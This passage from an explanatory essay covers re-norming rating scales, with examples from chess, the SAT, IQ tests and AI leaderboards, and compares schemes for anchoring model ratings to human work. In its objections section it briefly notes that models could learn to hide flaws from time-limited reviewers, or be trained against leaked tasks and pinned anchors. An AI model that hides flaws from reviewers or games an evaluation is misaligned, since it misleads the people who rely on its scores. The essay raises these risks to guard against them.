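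Even fresh grades fail if the grading standard is out of date. For example, a customer-service leaderboard might use written replies, graded for accuracy and tone, as its anchors, while the company now has its agents issue refunds and change bookings. If the judge still agrees with the human grades on every anchor, and with graders who apply the old criteria to new conversations, none of the checks above would raise an alarm. Yet a polite, accurate message is weak evidence that the customer got the right refund. Li's method assumes that the human labels remain a valid reference, and Li suggests periodically relabelling the anchors against the current standard. But the operator first has to notice that the standard has changed, which requires new results on a human-grounded measure of current work, such as the share of refunds that agents handled correctly.

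## Re-norming: when and how to reset the scale

When a scale has drifted too far, or its standard no longer fits the work, the operator has to reset it. One way is to change the published numbers by a rule, as SSDF did when it took 100 points off every chess program in 2000. Another is to define a new scale and publish a conversion, so that old scores stay readable. A third is to collect results from a new reference group and redefine the scale from them, which is *re-norming* in the strict sense. Only re-norming updates an outdated reference group, but readers still need a conversion to interpret the old scores.

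### FIDE changes 350,000 ratings

The chess federation FIDE changed its numbers by a rule on 1 March 2024. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, had found that players with a 200-point advantage were scoring 68%, when the Elo formula predicts 76%. Between 1000 and 2000, differences in playing strength were only about 60% as large as differences in rating. FIDE therefore gave every player below 2000 a one-time increase:

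$$R_{\text{new}} = R + 0.4\,(2000 - R) = 0.6R + 800$$

FIDE moved a player rated 1000 to 1400, and one rated 1500 to 1700. A 200-point gap shrank to 120 points, for which the formula predicts that the higher-rated player will score 67%, close to the real results. This corrects the unit, as Tomic had wanted to do for chess programs, but FIDE compressed the ratings instead of changing the 400 in the formula.

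The rule kept all players in the same order and left ratings above 2000 unchanged. But it broke comparisons over time, since a club player whose rating went from 1500 to 1700 that day had not improved. Because the rule is linear, anyone can reverse it to recover the ratings from before the change.

Sonas thought the ratings had spread because newcomers started too low and then took points from established players. FIDE therefore also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400 and began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's first results. Otto Milvang, a Norwegian arbiter, doubted that this would be enough. As TarjeiJS reported in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, Milvang expected underrated juniors to keep taking points from their opponents. Milvang also noted that the average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and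 that compressing the ratings can't show whether this difference is real.

vladchess (2025), in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, with players piling up at the new minimum. About 3,500 players joined each month, many presumably with low ratings, so the falling average doesn't prove Milvang right. Repeating Sonas's comparison of predicted and actual results on games since the change would be a better test.

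### The SAT moves its average back to 500

The SAT, a US college entrance exam, reports verbal and maths scores from 200 to 800. Until 1995, its scale was based on about 10,000 students from 1941, whose average was 500. By 1990, a much broader group was taking the exam. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) gives the averages for that year's reference group as 422 in verbal and 475 in maths. A student who scored 450 in both was above average in verbal but below average in maths.

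The verbal scale also no longer worked properly at the top. On some editions a perfect paper converted to only 760 to 780, but the College Board, which owns the exam, reported it as 800. Leaving out one question could then lower a score by 30 or 40 points.

In April 1995 the College Board switched to a scale based on 1,052,000 students from the class of 1990. It did not need to test anyone, because it already had their scores. Dorans and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service built the conversion in three steps:

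1. For each old score $x$, find the share $F(x)$ of the 1990 group who scored at or below it, after smoothing out irregularities.
2. Find the point $z$ on a standard normal curve that has the same share below it.
3. Set the new score to $500 + 110z$, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Position in the 1990 group | Old verbal score | Old maths score | New score in either section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 570 | 650 | 640 |
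| Top 25% | 500 | 560 | 570 |
| Middle | 420 | 470 | 500 |
| Top 90% | 280 | 310 | 360 |

The conversion never reversed the order of two students who had taken the same edition, and published tables let people convert scores in both directions. Averages needed separate tables because the maths conversion is curved. For example, two students' old maths scores of 310 and 650 average 480, which converts to about 508, but their new scores of 360 and 640 average 500.

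Anyone who used a cut-off score had to change it. The NCAA, which runs US college sport, raised its minimum combined score from 700 to 820, as Herszenhorn reported in *S.A.T. With Familiar Anxiety but New (Higher) Scoring* (1995), and college guidebooks went out of date. The College Board kept the 200-to-800 range, despite the usual advice to use new numbers when scores change meaning. As a compromise, it printed an "R" next to recentred scores until 2001.

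A verbal SAT score of 730 became 800. One objection, in The Dartmouth's *SAT recentering defines down success* (1995), was that this left fewer scores to separate above-average students. That is true of the reported scores, but some of the old distinctions came from stretching the best papers' scores up to 800. A new scale also can't remove bias from the questions, and FairTest, a watchdog group, called the reset a "cosmetic change" that left the exam's biases in place, according to Diegmueller's *S.A.T. To Realign Scores for First Time in Half a Century* (1994).

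The most serious criticism came from the education historian Diane Ravitch, who said that setting both averages to 500 hid how much further verbal scores had fallen than maths scores since 1941. *SAT, ACT Scores Up, But Racial Gaps Remain* (Ponessa, 1996) reports the College Board president's reply that the scale should reflect today's students. Both were right, because one number can't show both a student's standing among current students and the change since 1941. The tables preserved the long trend, but only for people who used them. Ravitch later complained that the *New York Times* had presented 1993 as the starting point for SAT scores, leaving out the 1960s peak.

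### IQ tests and the Flynn effect

Every 10 to 15 years, publishers of IQ tests test a new reference sample and reset its average to 100. For most of the twentieth century, Americans' performance rose by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. A test with old norms therefore gives scores that are too high. As a commentator pointed out in Education Week (1994), re-norming lowers scores after people have improved and raises them after a decline, as it did on the SAT.

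For the person tested, the effect can look like a loss of ability. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* (Kanaya and Ceci, 2018) compared children whom schools had tested twice. The 69 who took the same version both times gained 1.8 points on average, while the 25 who moved from the 1970s version to its 1991 replacement lost 7.6. Earlier research summarised in the paper found that a drop of about five points led to significantly more diagnoses of intellectual disability, because many children had previously scored just above the cut-off of 70.

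Publishers measure how far the norms have moved with a *bridge study*, in which the same people take both the old and new versions of a test. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman analysed one for the leading adult test in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024). In 2023, 186 people took the two versions about four weeks apart, some starting with the old one and some with the new so that practice would affect both equally. They averaged 101.6 on the old norms and 99.7 on the new. The difference over about 15 years was therefore 1.9 points (1.2 a decade), compared with the 4 to 5 points expected at the usual rate.

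Sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The two scores correlated at 0.92, so with the usual standard deviation of 15, the differences between each test-taker's two scores would have a standard deviation of about $15\sqrt{2(1-0.92)} = 6$ points. The average of 186 such differences has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, which puts the rate between 0.7 and 1.8 points a decade.

However, the publisher had also changed the test. The overall score now came from seven subtests instead of ten, with less weight on memory and speed. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) found that gains between 1957 and 1999 differed substantially across subtests. A different mix of subtests could therefore produce a smaller Flynn effect even if people were improving as fast as before. The bridge study measured the combined effect of new norms and new content, and can't separate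 them.

The difference matters in US courts, which cannot sentence people with an intellectual disability to death. Winter and colleagues describe a prisoner who scored 80 in 2024 on norms that were 16.5 years old, in a state with a limit of 75. The standard correction subtracts 5 points, which lowers the score to the limit. A correction of 1.2 points a decade would subtract only 2, leaving the score at 78 and the prisoner ineligible for the exemption. Operators who reuse an old conversion rate take a similar risk, so each reset needs its own bridge study.

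### How AI leaderboards reset

AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares each model with a fixed baseline, originally used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline. Version 2.0 replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo and also changed the judge. Arena-Hard 2.0 likewise introduced new prompts, baselines and judges.

If only the baseline changes, the Bradley–Terry model gives an approximate conversion. Suppose the new baseline is 300 Elo points stronger than the old one. A model that used to win 90% of its comparisons will win 62%, and one that used to win 60% will win 21%. Both look worse, and the gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to 41, although neither model has changed. If the judge changes too, no formula can give the conversion, and the operator has to run the same models under both versions. The College Board kept such changes apart by introducing a new exam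 format in 1994, a year before the new scale.

Replacing a test in a composite index can also change models' scores by different amounts. Artificial Analysis has replaced tests in its Intelligence Index, including GDPval-AA. Suppose two models score 95 and 90 on a test that makes up a quarter of an index, and 40 and 20 on its harder replacement. The first model's index score falls by 13.75 points and the second's by 17.5. When a new version shifts the scores, as version 2.1 of GDPval-AA did, a testing body would publish a conversion from old scores to new ones. Epoch AI warns that refitting its index can shift scores slightly even without a new version, and that it may revisit the two values it holds fixed.

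Agent Arena's changes in autumn 2026 went further, because they altered what two of its signals measure. Until 30 September, Steerability measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge and gives repeated corrections extra weight.

No table could convert the old scores, because they don't show how often each model made mistakes. In an invented example of 100 turns, model A makes 5 mistakes and fixes 3 when corrected, while model B makes 20 and fixes 16. The old measure gives A 60% and B 80%. If the new measure were simply the share of turns without a mistake, A would get 95% and B 80%. Arena can therefore get comparable figures only by rescoring the stored sessions.

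Arena has promised to rescore old sessions, as it has for the command-line signal it redefined on 12 October. Rescoring is better than a conversion table because it scores each session directly under the new definition. Arena had already done something similar in October 2025, when it narrowed its definition of coding prompts and applied the new rule to old votes.

The command-line signal got a new error detector and a new formula on the same day. The old detector had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures. Scoring the stored sessions with the new detector and the old formula would show how much each change contributed. Arena also renamed this signal from Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability, which helps readers see that they shouldn't compare the old and new scores. Steerability kept its name, so someone comparing figures from August and October could easily miss the change.

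### A procedure for resetting

Operators should decide in advance what will trigger a reset, because an operator who first sees how a reset would affect the ranking can favour a particular model, or appear to. Dorans suggests acting when average scores move far from the middle of the scale, when scores cluster at one end, or when the reference group is no longer relevant. A leaderboard could reset when the best model beats the baseline more than 90% of the time, when a provider withdraws the judge, or when human grades for new models fall outside the published error in two consecutive editions.

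Resetting the scale too often is also harmful. The SAT's early administrators set a new scale every year, so scores from different years weren't comparable. Administrators then kept the 1941 scale for over 50 years. A 1961 review advised against a reset when the verbal and math averages were only 20 points apart, and by 1990 the gap had reached about 50.

Once a trigger has fired, the operator can proceed as follows:

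1. Freeze the old version, including its prompts, judge, settings and code.
2. Run a bridge study with the same systems under both versions. Include weak and strong systems from several companies, and any human work on the scale, so that the human reference point carries over.
3. If several parts are changing, test them one at a time on at least some of the systems.
4. Publish a conversion table with its error, and the old and new scores of every bridge system.
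5. Publish both versions side by side for a few months, so that users can convert their own cut-offs.
6. Put a version label on every score, and preferably move the new scale to a range that nobody could confuse with the old one.

The conversion table needs to show two kinds of error. Suppose 25 systems take part in the bridge study, and their old scores have a mean of 1300 and a standard deviation of 120. The best-fitting line is new = 0.8 × old + 300, and individual systems' new scores typically differ from it by 18 points.

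| Old score | New score | Margin for the average system with that score | Margin for one particular system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1180 | ±14 | ±39 |
| 1300 | 1340 | ±7 | ±37 |
| 1500 | 1500 | ±14 | ±39 |

Adding more systems to the bridge study would narrow the third column but hardly affect the fourth, because some systems really do better under one version than the other. The same is true of IQ scores. The IQ bridge study measured the average difference to within about a point, but one person's two scores could easily differ by ten. Converted scores are good enough for a chart of general progress, but for a decision about one model, the operator should run that model under the new version.

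Small errors may build up over several resets, so it is useful to compare distant editions directly. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) describes such a check. The testing service gave a 2005 edition of the SAT again alongside a 2010 one and recalculated the old edition's score conversion. The reading and maths scales had drifted upwards moderately at most.

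Sometimes a bridge study is impossible, for example because a provider withdrew the old judge without warning and nobody had saved enough results. The operator should then end the trend line at the break and start a new one. Joining the lines would make the change of method look like a change in the models.

### A fixed human norm or a current one

An operator whose scale includes human work also has to decide whose work to use. Suppose the work of professionals without AI in 2025 defines 1000 on an Elo-type scale, and the best model scores 1150. By 2027, professionals use AI and their work would score 1100, while the best model has reached 1250.

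| Best model's win rate against | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals of 2025, without AI | 70% | 81% |
| Professionals of the same year | 70% | 70% |

The fixed norm shows the model's progress, but the current norm gives 70% in both years, just as it would if neither people nor models had improved. Graders can tell these cases apart by comparing the professionals' work from 2027 directly with the saved work from 2025. The newer work should win 64% of the time, which corresponds to the missing 100 points. Publishing this figure as a separate series lets readers convert from one norm to the other.

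AI use complicates a current norm in a way that has no parallel in IQ testing, because the systems being ranked now help produce the human work. If professionals submit a model's draft with light edits, that model will win about half its comparisons with them, however good or bad it is, and its score will mostly reflect what they added to the draft. Operators should therefore record which model each professional used and report comparisons with that model separately.

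Changes in who does the work can also move a current norm. SAT averages fell partly because many more kinds of students began taking the exam. If AI drives the weaker freelancers out of a trade, the average quality of human work will rise even if nobody gets better at the job. Having some of the same professionals repeat the exercise each time would separate their improvement from the effect of people entering or leaving the trade.

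Users of IQ scores face the same choice. Disability services use current norms because they need to know how a person compares with people today. A researcher studying change across generations has to hold the norm fixed. For a leaderboard, it is safer to define the scale by the fixed norm and add the current norm as a second reference point, because unaided work will be harder to collect later than aided work.

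## Four anchoring schemes compared

An operator who wants ratings to reflect performance outside the leaderboard can choose among four complete schemes. One fixes a single model's rating at a chosen number. Another keeps a fixed set of answers that people have graded and checks the judge against it. A third enters people in the same contests as the models. The last periodically measures useful work and links the ratings to the results. The schemes require anywhere from almost no effort to thousands of expert hours a year.

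### One pinned model

GDPval-AA uses the scheme that takes the least work, in which the operator only has to choose a model, run it and pin its score. It pins DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Artificial Analysis does the same on AA-Briefcase, its private test of longer office projects, where it pins GPT-5.5 at 1000.

Pinning a model's score sets only the numerical level, so it can't reveal a wrong unit or a wrong ranking. Failures of the pin are also hard to see, because the pinned model's score stays fixed whatever goes wrong. Usually, all the other models' scores shift together instead.

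A change in the anchor itself would shift every other model's score. Artificial Analysis lists a later release, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, separately at 1746. If DeepSeek had served that release under the old name and the operator had kept that name pinned at 1600, every other model would have dropped by 146 points. An earlier update would have caused a larger drop, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that V4 Flash went from 1189 to 1559 with its July release, although the model's size had not changed.

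Freezing published scores can protect them from later drift. When a model joins the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis freezes its AA-Briefcase rating and converts it to $(R - 500)/2000$, limited to between 0 and 1. Models added in June and December then have ratings from different pools. If live ratings fell by 40 points in between, the older model would keep an undeserved advantage of 0.02 on this component. At a weight of 15%, that is 0.3 index points, a small error to accept for stable scores.

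The choice of pinned model matters much more if every other model is compared only against it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that this choice then affects the results about as much as the choice of judge.

### A frozen set of human-labelled answers

In this scheme, people grade a few hundred answers once, and the judge grades the same answers again whenever something may have changed. The operator can also use the human grades to correct the judge's pass rates, which anchors the scale to human grades. Grading 200 answers takes people 200 hours if two reviewers grade each answer and each verdict takes half an hour.

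NAEP's trend scoring works this way. The nearest AI example is HealthBench, which keeps a written human standard fixed instead of individual grades. It has 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 to apply them. Keeping an old judge model makes scores comparable for as long as the provider offers that model.

Human labels also help when a judge has to be replaced. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had selected partly for its agreement with human judgement. Most models moved by less than one point on the Intelligence Index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. Because these tests make up only part of the index, scores on the tests themselves must have moved further. A fourth test changed in the same update, which makes it harder to tell how much of the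 movement came from the new grader.

Frozen labels apply to old answers, so only fresh human grades would show that the judge is missing newer models' subtler mistakes. If the frozen tasks leak, scores rise on them but not on new tasks.

### People as contestants

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 57 text games that call for skills such as planning, bluffing and persuasion. Models play each other and human visitors to the site, who share one leaderboard entry called "Humanity". Ratings come from TrueSkill, a system from online gaming that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. The shared entry takes the operator little effort and lets readers immediately compare models with people.

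However, the mix of players that make up "Humanity" changes. Suppose half the visitors are 200 Elo points stronger than a certain model and half are 200 points weaker, so that together they score 50% against it. If the stronger players start playing three-quarters of the games, "Humanity" will score 63% and gain 92 points even though nobody has improved.

Mixing players of different skill in one entry also shrinks rating gaps. A model rated 400 points above the average of the original visitors should lose 9% of its games against an average player. Against the mixed group it loses 14%, because the stronger half wins 24% of its games against the model, and the fitted lead is only 322 points. Separate entries for beginners, regular players and experts would reduce both problems. They would also put several human reference points on the scale, which would let evaluators check its unit.

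Some losses say little about skill at the game. Guertler and colleagues note that models sometimes misunderstand the format or reveal their cards.

Finished human work is a more stable anchor than a changing group of people. The Remote Labor Index fixes the rating of its human deliverables at 1,000. To build it, Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers for an average of $41 a project, although the projects in the final set had originally cost about $630 on average. They collected 550 projects this way, but the final set has only 240 from all sources, so most of the purchases went unused. Buying old work is still far cheaper than commissioning it. The larger expense is having people compare it with the models' work.

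AI judges would be cheaper, but they may rank the human entry incorrectly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the ratings to a human baseline in version 2 of GDPval-AA. *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, puts this baseline at about 1000. The version 2 ratings that OpenAI quoted in July therefore had a human reference point. Version 2.1 later replaced it with DeepSeek's model.

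On that scale, GPT-5.5's score of 1,494 implies that it beats professionals 95% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 962 implies 45%. Their win-or-tie rates on GDPval itself were 84.9% and 67.3%. Counting ties as half a win would narrow the gap between the two figures for Gemini but widen it for GPT-5.5. A single human entry fixes only one point on the scale, so the size of a rating point can still be wrong above and below it.

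People also become less useful as contestants once they nearly always lose. Distinguishing a 97% win rate from a 98% one takes about 3,800 comparisons per model, while distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385, even though both differences equal roughly 70 rating points.

### A periodic outcome study

The operator can also have clients or qualified reviewers decide which work from a sample of systems they would accept, and then link the ratings to those results. No AI leaderboard appears to do this regularly. SSDF's tournament games against people were an early equivalent in chess, and Ho and colleagues did a one-off version when they linked their index to METR's time horizons.

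Of the four schemes, only this one tests the order and the unit directly. It is also the slowest and most expensive, and it can't detect anything between studies. If it failed, new systems would fall consistently above or below the line fitted to older ones.

| Fault | Pinned model | Frozen labelled answers | People in the pool | Outcome study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong origin | Missed | Caught, for the labelled kind of task | Caught, if people judge | Caught |
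| Wrong unit | Missed | Partly caught, if the answers range from poor to excellent | Missed with a single human entry | Caught, within the range of systems studied |
| Wrong order | Missed | Caught only for models with labelled answers | Caught if people judge the contests | Caught, for the systems studied |
| Judge change | Missed, unless saved contests are run again | Caught quickly | May show as a jump in the human rating | Caught at the next study |
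| Leaked anchors | Pinned model's answers can become a training target | Scores rise falsely | Human work can leak too | Avoided with fresh tasks |
| Models beyond human level | Ranking continues without a human meaning | Works while people can grade | Loses precision | Works while people can recognise a good outcome |

### A combined scheme for 40 models

The schemes miss different faults, so an operator can combine cheap continuous checks with occasional expensive ones. For example, a leaderboard might rank 40 models on office work and add six more each quarter from April. All figures in this example are illustrative except the prices taken from the Remote Labor Index.

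AI judges compare the models on 300 private tasks. Each model takes part in 600 of the 12,000 comparisons, which gives its rating a margin of about 29 points. The operator holds the average rating of five open-weight models from different companies fixed. Each task also has a version that a professional finished before AI tools were common. If about as many purchases go unused as in the Remote Labor Index, the operator has to buy roughly 800 pieces of work at $41 each, or $33,000 in total.

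The human-grounded measure is the share of a system's work that a qualified reviewer would accept. Reviewers also see the professionals' work, without knowing which is which.

| When | What people do | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| January | Two reviewers grade each of 200 answers for the frozen set | 400 |
| January | Acceptance study of 12 systems and the professionals' work, 100 tasks each | 1,300 |
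| April, July, October | Acceptance study of four new systems, two returning ones and the professionals' work, 100 tasks each | 2,100 |
| April, July, October | Two reviewers grade each of 50 answers, ten of them from the frozen set | 300 |
| **Year** | | **4,100** |

At half an hour per verdict, this comes to 2,050 hours, or $123,000 at $60 an hour. GDPval's more careful procedure takes about as many hours for one model, while this scheme covers 24 systems, with a rougher result for each.

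The judge regrades 50 of the frozen answers every week and all 200 before any change to its version or prompt. Reviewers regrade ten old answers in each later batch to check whether they have become stricter.

**January.** The 12 systems range from 1,290 to 1,710 points. Writing $H$ for the acceptance rate, the fitted line is

$$400\log_{10}\frac{H}{1-H} = 0.6\,(R - 1400)$$

A model rated 1,400 should have half its work accepted, and one rated 1,700 should have 74% accepted. Reviewers accept 80% of the professionals' work. If systems typically lie 30 points from the line for reasons other than sampling, the interval for the acceptance rate of an ungraded model at 1,700 runs from 64% to 82%. Grading 100 of its answers would give an interval about as wide. But the result from grading would hold even if the model were quite unlike the 12 systems used to fit the line, so the operator has reviewers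 grade the newest models.

In April, the provider announces that it will retire the judge model. The replacement agrees with the old judge on the anchors less often than either judge agrees with itself when rerun. The operator therefore has the new judge rescore all the saved comparisons, and shows both sets of ratings until July.

In July, the four new systems have an average rating of 1,750, for which the line predicts 77% acceptance, plus or minus 8 points. Reviewers accept 68%. The operator marks the conversion above 1,700 as provisional but does not change the scale, because a single miss just outside the margin could be chance.

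In October, the next four systems average 1,790. The line predicts a 79% acceptance rate, but reviewers accept 69%. This is the second consecutive miss, which triggers a reset the following January. Both predictions came from the same January line, so the misses aren't independent, and the reset starts by refitting the line to all 24 systems. Losing three of the five pinned models also triggers a reset, as does a judge change after which the operator can't rescore the old comparisons.

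The entry for one of July's models might look like this:

| Published beside the score | Example |
|---|---|
| Rating | 1,742 ± 29 |
| Work accepted | 71% (61% to 79%), measured on 100 tasks |
| Professionals' work accepted | 80% |
| Versions | Judge 2, scale 1, July study |
| Cost per task | $1.40 |

For a model outside the study, the second row would show the label "estimated from rating" and the wider interval. Artificial Analysis already publishes the rating, its margin and the cost per task for GDPval-AA, so the additions would take up little space.

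### Objections to the combined scheme

**Published anchors become training targets.** Developers can train a model on leaked tasks or train it specifically to beat the pinned models. Suppose all opponents are equally strong, and a new model would win 60% of its contests against them, but special training raises this to 80% against the five pinned ones. If the leaderboard has 40 models and pairs them evenly, those five supply about 13% of the new model's contests, so its rating rises by around 19 points. If the anchor were the only opponent, the same training would raise the rating by 170 points.

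Leaked tasks are the greater danger. In response, Artificial Analysis increased tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% of its index in version 4.3. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private. Private tasks can still leak, because a company receives them whenever somebody tests its hosted model. The operator should therefore replace perhaps a third of the tasks each year and compare scores on the old and new tasks.

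Developers may also train models to please the reviewers. That is a better target than pleasing an AI judge, but a model could still learn to hide flaws from reviewers who have only half an hour. A longer second review of some accepted work would show how often this happens.

It is largely true that a few linked systems can't support a curve. With the 12 January systems, a test would detect a bend in the relationship 80% of the time only if the bend pulled the top system about 75 points away from the best straight line, enough to cut its acceptance from 74% to 65%. With 24 systems spread over the same range, the detectable bend would be about 58 points, which is still large.

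More elaborate curves won't help, since there isn't enough data to choose between them. The combined scheme limits the error from a wrong curve by grading four of the six new models directly each quarter. The error then mainly affects models that nobody has studied, whose entries are marked as estimates.

**Usefulness differs by user.** Suppose reviewers accept 90% of model X's spreadsheets and 50% of its legal drafts, compared with 75% and 70% of model Y's. With equal weights, Y leads by 72.5% to 70%, yet an accountant should choose X, so no single anchor can be right for both accountants and lawyers.

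Reporting each field separately helps, but it gives only rough estimates for individual models. If the 100 tasks cover five fields, each model has 20 per field, and a 70% acceptance rate has a margin of 20 percentage points. Pooling 24 systems gives 480 verdicts per field, enough to show that reviewers accept much less legal work than expected from the ratings. The operator can publish that as a general warning, but a law firm choosing between X and Y needs to test those two models on its own work.

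**The combined scheme may cost more than it is worth.** A buyer who only wants the best of three similarly priced models doesn't need a scale with an origin or a unit. About 150 human comparisons between two models are enough to detect a 60–40 preference 80% of the time, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. At half an hour each, those comparisons cost about $4,600, compared with $156,000 for the combined scheme. The buyer still needs human judgments, because AI judges can rank the models in the wrong order.

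The larger sum makes sense when a decision depends on the level of a model's score, such as whether to drop human review of a certain kind of document. Suppose 500 organisations use the leaderboard for such decisions, and better anchoring saves 2% of them from a mistake that costs $20,000. The benefit is $200,000, slightly more than the cost. With 100 such organisations it would be $40,000, and the operator would do better to pin several models, keep a small labelled set and state that the ratings show only how the models rank.

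### When people can no longer do or grade the work

Once no person can do a task as well as the models, people are no longer useful as contestants, but they can still grade the results. Once they can't grade reliably either, their acceptance of a result is no longer a sound anchor, because a reviewer may accept a long technical design whose flaw is too deep to find.

Some outcomes remain clear even then, such as whether a patient recovers or a forecast comes true. These are still fully human-grounded, because people care about the result itself and don't need to follow the reasoning that produced it. Where such results take years or never arrive, there are three substitutes.

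**Planted or checkable answers.** The operator can hide known errors in a document and count how many a model finds. Suppose the model finds 36 of 40 planted errors and also points out 18 original errors, which experts then confirm. If the original errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, there are about $18/0.9 = 20$ of them, so the model missed about two. That assumption is doubtful, because errors that survived earlier checks are probably harder to find. Humans still define what counts as an error, but this scheme no longer compares the model with human performance.

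Test writers can also start from the answer and work back to a question. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) had an AI model invent rules and write out the series they produce. One rule is "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element", which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O. The examinee sees the opening of a series and must supply the next five terms. An item qualifies only if a search finds no similarly simple rule that fits the opening but continues differently.

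A small model then has to continue the series with the help of a hint. This sets the item's difficulty in bits:

$$Kt = \min_{p}\left[c(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau(p \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the series and $p$ is a hint that lets the small model continue it correctly. The term $c$ is the number of bits needed to encode the hint, which is low if the hint is easy to guess from $x$. The term $\tau$ is the number of tokens the small model processes and writes. A 40-bit hint and 1,024 tokens give a difficulty of 50 bits. Because the small model only has to follow the hint, it can certify items that it could never solve without one.

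With Qwen3-14B as the small model, 51 of 151 items passed every check. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79 across 12 examinees. The strongest examinee, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a fitted success rate that drops below one in three at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. The test can therefore still measure better models, although few of its items are that difficult.

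**Expert teams with more time.** A team with a week and good tools can catch errors that a single reviewer misses in an hour. The operator can check whether the team's verdicts are sound by varying how much time it gets. Suppose single reviewers accept 80 of 100 answers after an hour on each, and teams of three accept only 62 after a day on each. The single reviewers were clearly too generous. If another day changes just one verdict, the teams have probably found most of the errors they can find. At eight hours a day, the first round of team reviews takes 2,400 person-hours, so this scheme suits a small sample of the most important work.

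Mixing in some answers with known flaws shows whether a team can tell good work from bad. Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for this test. The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent had only 2.5% of its projects accepted, and two people who accepted work at random at that rate would agree 95% of the time. Chance agreement is also high when nearly everything passes. With this approach, "human-grounded" means that the verdict is the best one people can reach with help, and that its error rate is known for the kinds of flaws that were planted.

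**Measures referenced to models.** The operator can also define difficulty by how models perform. Artificial Analysis made a hard 40-problem subset of CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics problems, by removing the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Wang and colleagues add harder items when a new model exceeds the range of their scale. Such scales can keep distinguishing between models long after people are no longer part of the comparison, and they need no human labels for each new model.

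Their numbers depend on the reference models, even when the unit looks absolute. On Hernández-Orallo's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate crosses 50% at about 160 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference and at about 152 with Phi-4. With the weaker Qwen3-8B, it crosses at about 239 bits, beyond the hardest item Qwen3-8B could certify. Nobody tested people on these items, and the only human parts of the scale are the language and general knowledge used to build the rules. An operator who moves to such a measure should label it "model-referenced" and end the human-acceptance column at the last study in which reviewers could still find planted flaws.
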